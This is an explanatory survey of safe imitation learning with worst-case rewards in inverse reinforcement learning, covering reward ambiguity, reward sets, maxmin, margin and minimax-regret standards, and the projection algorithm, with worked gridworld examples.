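# Safe imitation learning with worst-case rewards: methods, excess caution, and comparison with posterior-based risk methods

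## Learning from demonstrations when the reward is unknown

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert (a person or a controller) performing it. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each situation with a number, and then computes behaviour that scores well under that rule. Demonstrations almost never identify a single reward, because many rewards would explain the same behaviour. A system that settles on the wrong one can do well in situations the expert encountered and badly everywhere else. In this research, safe imitation learning means choosing behaviour that performs well even though the true reward is unknown.

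Learning from demonstrations is useful because people can often do a task without being able to specify its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, distance from the kerb and many other things. Although they were competent drivers, Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could confidently state the weights. Economists also have to infer unknown rewards when they study how workers choose jobs or physicians choose treatments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic tool for this, the dynamic discrete choice model, is the same probabilistic model as a common form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), provided that their assumptions about noise match.

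### States, policies and returns

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made one step at a time. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the average total reward it collects, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. In the basic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem, the learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward function.

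A robot on six tiles is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| D: plain | E: plain | F: plain |
| A: start | B: gravel | C: charging dock |

The robot starts on A, moves one tile per step, and stops permanently once it reaches the dock. If it goes straight, it is on gravel at step 1 and on the dock at step 2. The detour through D, E and F avoids the gravel and reaches the dock at step 4. Let γ be 0.9.

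We now assume the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of measurable features of the state. The three features here are whether the tile is the dock, whether it is gravel and whether it is red, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. No tile is red yet. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

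The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. In the order dock, gravel, red, the straight route has feature expectations (0.81, 0.90, 0), because 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9¹ = 0.90. The detour has (0.656, 0, 0), because 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. Abbeel and Ng get from these totals to the return in three steps:

return of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

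Writing the reward in its linear form allows the weights to be moved outside the sum and the average, because they are the same at every step. With weights of 1 for the dock, −0.5 for gravel and 0 for red, the straight route has a return of 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 and the detour has a return of 0.656.

The rest of the field relies on two consequences of this. First, policies with equal feature expectations earn equal returns whatever the weights w are, so a learner can match an expert's performance without knowing what the expert valued. The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng did in a driving simulator from a single two-minute drive. Second, mixing policies averages their feature expectations, so a robot that flips a fair coin at the start to choose its route has feature expectations halfway between those of the two routes,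 (0.733, 0.45, 0).

The occupancy measure is more detailed than the feature expectations. It gives the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. For the detour, the entries are 1 for moving up from A, 0.9 for moving right from D, 0.81 for moving right from E, 0.729 for moving down from F, and 0.656 for the arrival at the dock. Multiplying each entry by the features of its tile and adding the results gives the feature expectations. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write this in matrix form. If u is the occupancy vector and Φ is the table of features, with one row per state-action pair, then μ = Φᵀu and the return is uᵀΦw. Kang multiplies every occupancy by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. This changes the scale but does not affect any comparison. Occupancies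 are useful for computation because they satisfy a set of linear equations, one per state, so finding the best policy for a known reward becomes a linear programme.

Linear rewards can express a lot, because the features can be as complicated as one likes. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a linear reward can represent any reward. The weight on one pair then carries no information about any other, however, so the learned reward does not generalise. If the true reward departs from the linear form by a small error, their guarantee of performance relative to the expert loosens by an amount proportional to the largest error.

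### Why not simply copy the actions?

Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward. It applies supervised learning to the demonstrations, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It is often the sensible method to try first because it is simple and needs no model of the environment, but it gives little guidance in states the expert never visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at one junction, but this gives it no basis for choosing a turn at a junction outside the demonstrations. A policy built on a learned reward could prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, wherever they are. Cloning also suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors lead the learner into states that are rare in the data, and it makes larger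 errors there.

Abbeel and Ng measured the difference on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried reward. Each move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Their simplest baseline repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than this baseline needed. The test somewhat favours IRL, because the features matched the structure of the true reward exactly and the learner had a perfect model of how moves worked. Copying can also be improved with the algorithm DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches and the learner retrains on them. This works if the expert is available while the learner practises and somebody is willing to let the half-trained learner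 act.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the expert takes the detour in the grid above and the dock has weight 1. The detour is at least as good as the straight route when 0.81 + 0.9 × (gravel weight) is at most 0.656, so the gravel weight must be −0.171 or lower. Both −0.2 and −20 fit. The demonstrations show that the expert dislikes gravel enough to walk two extra steps, but they don't show whether gravel is mildly or extremely bad. Any weight for red tiles, positive or negative, also fits.

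In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with heuristics that prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Amin and Singh distinguish its causes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no number of demonstrations can rule it out. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to every state, also leaves the optimal decisions unchanged. The added amount must also apply to the state after the robot stops, because otherwise a bonus per step would teach it never to dock. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial, like the choice between counting in dollars or cents.

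Amin and Singh are more concerned with the case where the observed behaviour cannot separate two rewards that really differ. In their example, an agent always walks the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also place some value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls settles which is true, because an agent that values y will sometimes go there when x is far away. If an experimenter can redesign the environment at will, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Inferring the reward from one fixed environment works poorly. On 10-by-10 grids with a maximum reward of 10, the best single-environment method they tried had an error of more than 5 on its worst square.

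More data from the same environment does not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise what remains ambiguous even with infinite data. Part of this ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. (Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to final states. It is unrelated to the feature table.) In the grid, let Φ be 1 on gravel and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto gravel then adds 0.9 to the reward, and stepping off one step later subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.9. The two cancel, so no policy gains or loses. The three tile weights cannot express this kind of reward, so using a short feature list removes some of the ambiguity by assumption.

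A noisy expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake reflects how much reward it loses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies experts of this type, who favour better actions without always taking the best. Its theorem shows that, in a fixed environment, their behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in places the expert never goes. Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. A deployed system gets into trouble in the unvisited places, where no refinement of the statistics can determine the reward.

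As Skalse and colleagues stress, however, this ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same outcome in the intended use. In the original grid, the detour is optimal by construction under every reward that fits, so a robot that stays there doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity.

### What "safe" covers

The uncertainty here is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. A true reward exists, and the right further evidence would narrow down what it is. Aleatoric risk comes from chance events in the environment, such as a wheel slipping on a wet tile, and remains even when the reward is known exactly. The two require different mathematics. A return is an average over chance outcomes, so a route that earns 0.6 on every run has the same return as one that earns 1.2 on half its runs and nothing on the rest. A method that protects only against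 unknown rewards therefore does not distinguish between them. Brown and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from related methods that imitate a cautious expert's attitude to chance events.

The methods compared in the following sections offer guarantees about average returns, not the absence of accidents, and these guarantees hold only if the true reward is among the candidates that the designer allowed. If the feature list omits pedestrians, caution about the feature weights will not protect them. Even when the true reward is among the candidates, the guarantee may be weak. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that the smallest achievable worst-case loss can still be too large to accept, in which case the designer must gather more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

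### Trust one reward, fear the worst, or weigh them all

Move the robot to a new building with the same floor plan, except that tile E is now red. Every path to the dock crosses either gravel or red. Take two candidate rewards, both with a dock weight of 1. In the gravel-averse reward, gravel has weight −0.9 and red has weight 0. In the red-averse reward, gravel has weight −0.2 and red has weight −0.81. Both fit the old demonstrations, since both put gravel below −0.171. The returns are:

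| | Gravel-averse reward | Red-averse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Route over gravel | 0 | 0.63 |
| Route over red | 0.656 | 0 |

A designer can trust a single estimate of the reward. If the algorithm happens to output the gravel-averse reward, the robot crosses the red tile and earns either 0.656 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli find that most existing reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the demonstrations, treat it as true, and don't estimate the loss if it is wrong.

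The designer can instead guard against the worst case by choosing the maxmin policy, which has the highest minimum return over the allowed rewards. This requires deciding which rewards to allow, but not judging which of them are more likely.

The remaining option is to use Bayesian methods to infer each reward's probability from the demonstrations, then weight the rewards by those probabilities. If the gravel-averse reward has probability 0.9, the route over red earns 0.59 on average and the route over gravel earns 0.063. Returns are linear in the weights, so the average return over many rewards equals the return under the average reward. Averaging alone is therefore similar to trusting one estimate, and it ignores how much the returns vary. To account for a one-in-ten chance of earning nothing, the designer has to add a measure of tail risk, such as the conditional value at risk, which averages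 only the worst outcomes.

How much that chance should count depends on the task. In Brown and colleagues' example, a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can probably carry on.

### The worst case as a game

The table above is also a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The robot picks a row to make the entry large, and an imagined adversary picks a column to make it small. The adversary is a device for finding the worst case.

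If the robot must commit to one route before the adversary chooses the reward, it gets 0 whichever route it picks, no better than staying at the start. If the adversary must commit first, the robot can take the better route for that reward. The adversary's best choice is then the red-averse reward, under which the robot gets 0.63 more than it does when it commits first.

Randomising closes the gap. Let the robot take the gravel route with probability p. It then averages 0.656 × (1 − p) under the gravel-averse reward and 0.63 × p under the red-averse one. The two are equal when p is about 0.51, and both are then 0.32. Any other p lowers one of them. The adversary can randomise as well: if it picks the gravel-averse reward with probability 0.49, both routes earn 0.32 and the robot cannot do better. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens in zero-sum games with finitely many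 options. Once both players may randomise, the best score that the row player can secure equals the lowest score to which the column player can hold it. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number, here 0.32, is the game value. In symbols, with π ranging over policies and w over weights, and with mixtures allowed on both sides:

max over π of min over w of w · μ(π) = min over w of max over π of w · μ(π)

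For IRL, the theorem means that an algorithm can improve either the policy against the current worst reward or the reward against the current best policy. Finding the worst reward is not enough to secure the guarantee. The adversary's mixture is equivalent to a single averaged reward, with weights of about 1 for the dock, −0.54 for gravel and −0.41 for red. A robot that only optimises this reward is indifferent between the routes, so it may well choose one outright, and its guarantee is then 0 again. The maxmin robot gets its guarantee of 0.32 by choosing its route at random. That figure is an average over the random choices, and if red tiles are as bad as the red-averse reward makes them, the robot still drives over one on 49% of its runs.

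## Setting up the worst case: allowed rewards and the standard of comparison

The robot's guarantee of 0.32 depends on limiting the adversary to two hand-picked rewards and their mixtures, and on scoring the robot by its own return. Different choices can produce a different policy from the same floor plan and demonstrations. The designer has to choose which rewards the adversary may use (the reward set) and whether to judge a policy by its own return, its lead over the expert, or its distance from the best achievable return.

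### Reward sets that ignore the demonstrations

A designer can use general knowledge about the features to define a reward set before observing the expert. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) requires the feature weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Requiring non-negative weights assumes that the designer knows the sign of every feature, so that more of a feature is never worse. A harmful feature has to enter with its sign reversed. For example, "gravel" becomes "gravel avoidance", which is −1 on gravel and 0 elsewhere. Making the weights sum to one fixes the scale of the reward and rules out all-zero weights.

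A policy's return is linear in the weights, so its minimum always occurs at a corner of the set, where one feature carries all the weight. The adversary therefore picks the feature on which the policy does worst. In the building with the red tile, the adversary can put all the weight on avoiding whichever hazard the robot crosses, so reaching the dock earns nothing. Staying on the start tile forever earns 0, which is better than the worst case for either route or any mixture of them. In the earlier game, the robot went to the dock only because both candidate rewards gave the dock a weight of 1.

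How much the designer assumes about the reward depends on the number of features. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) observe in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that with a single feature, the designer already knows the reward and the problem is an ordinary MDP. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better. A designer who is unsure of the signs of the feature weights can add the negative of each feature, which at most doubles the number of features.

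Abbeel and Ng had left the signs open from the start. Their 2004 reward set is a norm ball, which contains every list of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. (Their algorithm uses a slightly larger ball, in which the squares sum to at most 1.) For every reward in the ball, the opposite reward is in it too, so knowledge of the features can't help the learner. Matching the expert can. If μE stands for the expert's feature expectations and ‖·‖₂ for the ordinary length of a vector, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

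|w · μ(π) − w · μE| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂

If the learner's feature expectations lie within 0.01 of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most 0.01 under every reward in the ball. Syed and Schapire point out a drawback of this bound. It also keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert, so when the expert performs badly, the learner performs almost as badly.

The two sets lead to different results when the expert is wasteful. Suppose the expert in the original building steps onto the gravel, returns to the start, steps onto the gravel again and reaches the dock at step 4. The expert's totals are then 0.656 for the dock and −1.629 for gravel avoidance. Under the norm ball, any learner whose totals differ from these earns less than the expert under some allowed reward, so the safest policy relative to the expert repeats the wasted steps. With known signs, the straight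 route's totals are higher than the expert's by 0.154 for the dock and 0.729 for gravel avoidance, so it earns at least 0.154 more than the expert under every allowed reward.

Neither set uses the demonstrations to exclude a reward, so the demonstrations matter only if the designer compares the learner with the expert. A learner that maximises its own worst-case return over either set ignores them.

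### Reward sets that the demonstrations narrow

If the expert is reasonably competent, then rewards under which the expert does terribly are implausible. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, keep only the weights under which the expert comes within ε of the best possible return:

w · μE ≥ w · μ(π) − ε for every policy π, with every weight between −1 and 1

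To test proposed weights, one computes the best policy for them and compares its return with the expert's. The set is convex, meaning a mixture of any two rewards in the set is also in the set.

Setting ε to 0 gives the exact feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use an explicit formula for it that Metelli and colleagues derived in 2021. In slightly simplified notation:

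r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

Here V can assign any number to each state, and E[V(s′)] is its average over the possible next states. These two terms are potential shaping again, and on their own they make all the actions in a state equally good. The last term, ζ, is a penalty that is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others, up to the designer's limit on rewards. A perfect expert's behaviour puts no limit on the penalty, which is why gravel weights of −0.2 and −20 both fitted the detour.

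The exact set is also hard to learn in large problems. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows at most quadratically with the number of states when the problem is small and the learner can query any state. It also proves that no method can learn the whole set efficiently in large or continuous state spaces without further assumptions, even if the reward and the transitions are linear in known features. It suggests treating compatibility as a matter of degree, so that a reward is more compatible with the demonstrations when the expert falls less short of the optimum under it. A designer can work out this shortfall for one reward at a time, and Huang and colleagues' test is the same comparison with a cut-off at ε.

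A designer with a probabilistic model of the expert can instead draw rewards from the posterior, as Brown and colleagues do with 2,000 samples in one test. Rewards that the demonstrations make implausible are rare among these samples. But if an adversary may pick any sample, a reward drawn once counts as much as one drawn 500 times. Drawing more samples can lower the worst case but never raise it, because the adversary keeps all its earlier options. Brown and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the worst fraction of the samples instead of taking the minimum.

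| Reward set | What it assumes | Do the demonstrations exclude rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights summing to one | The designer knows the sign of every feature | No |
| Norm ball | The weights are bounded; their signs are unknown | No |
| Expert within ε of optimal | The expert loses at most ε | Yes |
| Exact feasible set | The expert is optimal | Yes |
| Posterior samples | A prior over rewards and a model of the expert's mistakes | Yes, by making some rewards unlikely |

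When no available route involves a feature, the demonstrations provide no information about its weight, whichever of these sets is used. The original building had no red tiles, so Huang and colleagues' definition allows them any weight from −1 to 1, and an adversary will choose −1 when the robot is on one. For such features, the worst case depends entirely on the limits the designer set or, with posterior samples, on the prior.

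### How large should epsilon be?

Take the original building again, with a dock weight of 1, a gravel weight of g and an expert who takes the detour. The expert falls short of the straight route by 0.154 + 0.9g whenever that number is positive. Requiring the shortfall to be at most ε gives:

| ε | Gravel weights that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.171 or lower |
| 0.1 | −0.06 or lower |
| 0.2 | 0.051 or lower |

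When ε is 0.2, the demonstrations no longer establish that the expert dislikes gravel at all. But too small an ε can exclude the true reward. If the true gravel weight is −0.1 and the expert takes the detour out of habit, the expert loses 0.064, so an ε of 0 excludes the true reward while an ε of 0.1 keeps it.

If ε is too large, the guarantee gets weaker because the adversary has more rewards to choose from, but it still holds. An ε that is too small makes the guarantee look better than it should, and the guarantee may not cover the true reward. This error can't be detected by checking whether the set of allowed rewards is empty, because the zero reward passes the test for any ε. An ε of 0 can be too small even for a perfect expert, because an average over a finite number of runs can put the expert's estimated return slightly below the optimum.

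The size of ε is also meaningful only once the designer fixes the scale of the rewards. Doubling every weight doubles the expert's shortfall, so any reward passes if its weights are small enough. The zero reward is a further problem if the designer wants to guarantee the robot's own return, because every policy earns 0 under it and so none can guarantee more. Fixing the dock weight at 1, as in the grid, excludes the zero reward. Huang and colleagues also mention a relative version, in which the expert must reach at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal return. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect this version, but adding a constant does.

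Lazzati and colleagues also allow a lower limit, so the expert's shortfall must lie between L and U. Raising U enlarges the set of allowed rewards. Setting L above 0 excludes the zero reward and every other reward under which the expert would be perfect, which is reasonable if the designer knows that the expert makes mistakes. But this may not weaken the adversary much, because the worst case over a set equals the worst case over all mixtures of its members, and a reward that L excludes can still be a mixture of two that remain.

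### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

A second, worse demonstrator can supply information that a perfect expert can't. Suppose another robot in the original building drives straight over the gravel, and the designer knows that this route's return is at most 0.5 below the detour's. Then 0.656 − (0.81 + 0.9g) is at most 0.5, so g is at least −0.727. Combined with the upper bound from the expert's detour, this puts the gravel weight between −0.727 and −0.171, which rules out −20.

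Poiani and colleagues prove in general that each suboptimal demonstrator with a known maximum loss gives an upper bound on the penalties ζ, but only for actions that this demonstrator takes and the optimal expert doesn't. The set of allowed rewards shrinks most when the suboptimal demonstrator behaves very differently from the expert but does nearly as well. A demonstrator who copies the expert excludes no rewards, and neither does a maximum loss that is set too high. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so a limit of 10 or more has no effect.

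That result still needs one optimal demonstrator. In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues dropped this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They give every demonstrator its own ε, build a reward set for each and keep the rewards that belong to all the sets. If the detour robot loses at most 0.1 against the best route and the gravel robot at most 0.5, the gravel weight lies between −0.727 and −0.06. Huang and colleagues had already combined experts in this way in 2018. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues add an analysis of when an extra demonstrator helps and how close the result comes to the set that an optimal demonstrator would have given.

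Adding a demonstrator shrinks the set of allowed rewards exactly when the demonstrator's shortfall under some reward still in the set is larger than its ε. A simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, is that ε is below α/n. Here α is the share of discounted time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and n is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators did visit. With a share of 0.2 and 50 visited pairs, ε would have to be below 0.004 to meet this condition. The threshold is so low because Kim and colleagues make the rewards of all state-action pairs sum to 1, so the average reward per pair is small.

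To measure what remains, they take the truly optimal policy and find its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. One theorem bounds this shortfall when some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. In the grid, the detour is the right policy if gravel is bad enough, and its largest shortfall is 0.1, which is the ε of the robot that takes it. The other theorem doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that every seriously wrong reward would make at least one demonstrator exceed its limit. This is possible only if the limits are close to the demonstrators' actual losses. Generous limits are safe, but this second guarantee doesn't hold for them.

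The experiments are consistent with the second theorem. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward to the pooled behaviour, the figures were 0.564 and 0.550. A flat reward would have scored 0, the best possible result on this measure, so the result also depends on how Kim and colleagues choose a reward from the set. They choose the one that most separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

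Their language-model test avoids this weakness. Five demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and the learned model had to prefer a correct answer to a nearly correct one. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. A flat reward would have scored 50%, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%. Both experiments evaluate one selected reward, so they show that the set contains useful information but do not test a worst-case policy.

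All of this assumes that somebody knows the limits. When nobody does, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values of ε and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. They list the lack of a more principled method as a limitation. This is serious for safety because judging validation performance requires an independent measure of success, and people often turn to demonstrations because they don't have one.

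### Three standards of comparison

Let W be the reward set. The most direct standard is the policy's own return:

max over π of min over w in W of w · μ(π)

The margin over the expert subtracts the expert's return under the same reward:

max over π of min over w in W of [w · μ(π) − w · μE]

Regret replaces the expert with the best policy for each reward, and minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible:

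min over π of max over w in W of [max over π′ of w · μ(π′) − w · μ(π)]

The MWAL and LPAL algorithms of Syed and colleagues maximise the worst-case margin. The best achievable value is never negative, because the learner could always copy the expert exactly and score 0. It can be positive, as with the wasteful expert above. This argument assumes that the learner can follow the expert's policy in the environment where it will work. In the building with the red tile, no route matches the totals that the expert achieved before the tile changed colour, so the worst-case margin over the old demonstrations can be negative for every policy.

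The margin also differs from strict imitation. Lazzati and Metelli use the absolute difference between the two returns as the loss for imitation, so outperforming the expert by 10 counts as an error of 10. Their loss for planning is regret, measured in the environment where the policy will run, which may differ from the one where the expert gave the demonstrations.

Minimax regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), work they first presented in 2009. Their adversary chooses a reward and an optimal policy for that reward. If a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy could earn over δ more than it under any reward in the set. They argue that the own-return standard is too conservative because it concentrates on rewards under which every policy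 does badly. Regret penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better.

This makes Kim and colleagues' theorems directly useful in worst-case planning. The truly optimal policy is available to the learner, so the minimax regret over their reward set can't exceed the gap that they bound. A learner that minimises its largest regret over this set loses at most that gap under the true reward, as long as every ε is large enough.

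Regret is harder to compute than the other two standards. For a fixed policy, the largest regret occurs at a corner of the reward set, as does the lowest return or margin. If the set has few corners, or is a list of samples, the designer can compute the best return for each corner or sample and then solve a single linear programme. Regan and Boutilier worked with a separate interval for the reward of each state-action pair. Even their small test problems, with 50 pairs, have 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. They search for the worst corner with a programme that has a yes-or-no variable for every pair, so exact answers are practical only for small problems, whereas maxmin needed only two linear programmes. A faster approximation for regret had an average error well under 10%.

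In those tests, the learner asked yes-or-no questions about individual rewards instead of watching demonstrations. On problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the regret method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and its policies along the way lost much less true return than maxmin policies did. Part of this advantage came from asking mostly about rewards that could change the decision, which left 67.8% of the initial uncertainty, measured by total interval length, unresolved. The results favour regret for choosing questions, but they are weaker evidence about a learner that has only a fixed set of demonstrations.

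### One choice, three answers

Huang and colleagues use a choice between two routes to show that the standard matters. The expert takes the top route.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's route) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

They set ε to 25. The expert loses nothing under reward 1 and 20 under reward 2, so both rewards are in the set, along with every mixture of them. If the learner takes the top route with probability t, it earns 90 + 10t under reward 1 and 90 − 20t under reward 2.

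The learner should take the bottom route if it is judged by its own return. The lower of the two returns is always 90 − 20t, which is highest when t is 0, so this route guarantees the learner 90.

Using the margin over the expert leads to the opposite choice. The learner's margin is 10t − 10 under reward 1 and 20 − 20t under reward 2. For every t below 1, the margin under reward 1 is lower, and it rises until t reaches 1. The learner therefore takes the top route, with a margin of 0.

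For minimax regret, the best possible return is 100 under reward 1 and 90 under reward 2, so the learner's regret is 10 − 10t under reward 1 and 20t under reward 2. Raising t lowers the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when t is 1/3, where both are 6.67. The learner therefore takes the top route a third of the time and the bottom route two thirds of the time.

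| Policy | Lowest return | Lowest margin over the expert | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always top | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Always bottom | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| One third top, two thirds bottom | 83.33 | −6.67 | 6.67 |

If the learner can't randomise, minimax regret also selects the bottom route, with a largest regret of 10.

Lowering ε affects the three standards differently. When ε is below 20, reward 2 is no longer allowed, but some mixtures of the two rewards still are. The lowest return on the top route becomes 90 − ε, so the own-return standard still selects the bottom route for any ε above 0, and the two routes tie at 0. The margin standard selects the top route throughout. Minimax regret takes the top route with probability 10/(10 + ε), which rises gradually as ε falls. At ε = 5, this probability is two thirds and the largest regret is 3.33. At ε = 0, the learner always follows the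 expert.

Huang and colleagues call the bottom route the correct solution to their problem and describe it as more robust. They are right if the goal is a minimum level of performance. A delivery service that fails below a return of 80 should take the bottom route, even if the expert would sometimes have done better. But the own-return standard depends on where each reward's zero is set. If we add 30 to both routes under reward 2, top earns 100 and bottom earns 120. The difference between the routes stays the same under each reward, but the own-return standard now selects the top route, because it guarantees 100 and the bottom route guarantees only 90. The margin and the regret don't change, because the added amount cancels. Demonstrations can't reveal such a constant, so own return is a sensible standard only when the designer has another reason to fix the zero, for example because the rewards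 are amounts of money.

The margin suits a system that replaces an expert whose performance people already accept. If a hospital switches from a physician's treatment policy to a learned one, a possible improvement doesn't justify the risk of doing worse than the physician. Brown and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that comparing with a baseline is more appropriate when a good one is available. The example shows the drawback, since the learner gives up a possible gain of 20 to avoid a possible loss of 10. A margin of 0 is also not very reassuring when the expert is poor.

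Minimax regret makes sense when there is no expert worth using as a benchmark and a missed opportunity counts as much as a loss, but it requires the rewards to be on comparable scales. If reward 2 were measured in units ten times as large, the routes would earn 7 and 9, and the regrets would be 10 − 10t and 2t. The learner would then take the top route five times out of six instead of one time in three.

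## Computing a policy at least as good as the expert

The margin over the expert was the first of the three standards to get practical algorithms with proofs. Three algorithms published between 2004 and 2008 are still the basic designs: the projection algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning) and LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning). Each takes a list of features, an estimate of the expert's feature expectations and a model of the environment, and returns a policy.

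A bad expert brings out the differences between them. Put the wasteful expert in the building with the red tile, and let the robot wait on a tile if it likes. The discounted feature totals are:

| | Dock | Gravel avoidance | Red avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful expert | 0.656 | −1.629 | 0 |
| Straight route over gravel | 0.81 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Route over red | 0.656 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Waiting at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

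The straight route beats the expert on two features and ties on the third, so a sensible learner should take it.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm builds a mixture of policies and moves the mixture's totals towards the expert's:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Subtract the mixture's totals from the expert's and use the differences as reward weights. Among weights of the same length, these favour the expert over the mixture the most.
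3. Solve the MDP for these weights, which gives a new policy.
4. Move the mixture's totals in a straight line towards the new policy's totals, stopping at the point nearest the expert's. The fraction of the way travelled is the probability that the new policy gets in the mixture.
5. Stop if the distance to the expert's totals is at most ε. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the robot starts with the policy of waiting. This policy's distance from the expert is 1.76, and the first weights are 0.656 for the dock and −1.629 for gravel avoidance. A negative weight on avoidance rewards gravel, so the best policy for these weights is to walk onto the gravel and stay there forever, which gives a gravel avoidance total of −9. Moving 18% of the way towards that policy reduces the distance to 0.656. The next weights reward only the dock, so the best policy is the straight route, and moving 45% of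 the way towards it reduces the distance to 0.44.

The distance keeps shrinking in later rounds, but matching the expert's totals is a poor target. A robot that takes the straight route on 81% of its runs, parks on the gravel for good on 10% and never leaves the start on 9% has exactly the expert's totals, so it counts as a perfect solution. Taking the straight route on every run counts as a failure because its totals are 0.745 away from the expert's. As the previous section showed, a learner that matches the totals does as well or as badly as the expert.

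To avoid this, Abbeel and Ng also let the algorithm return the list of policies it found, instead of a mixture, so that a person can choose one. For every allowed reward, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. The robot's list already contains the straight route, which most people would pick. With k features, the person has to inspect at most k + 1 policies, but must be able to recognise a good one.

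The number of rounds needed is at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithmic factor. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) removed the logarithmic factor by showing that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here, the set contains the totals of every possible mixture of policies, and its corners are the totals of deterministic policies. Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid has 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies, too many to list, but solving one MDP finds the corner needed in each round.

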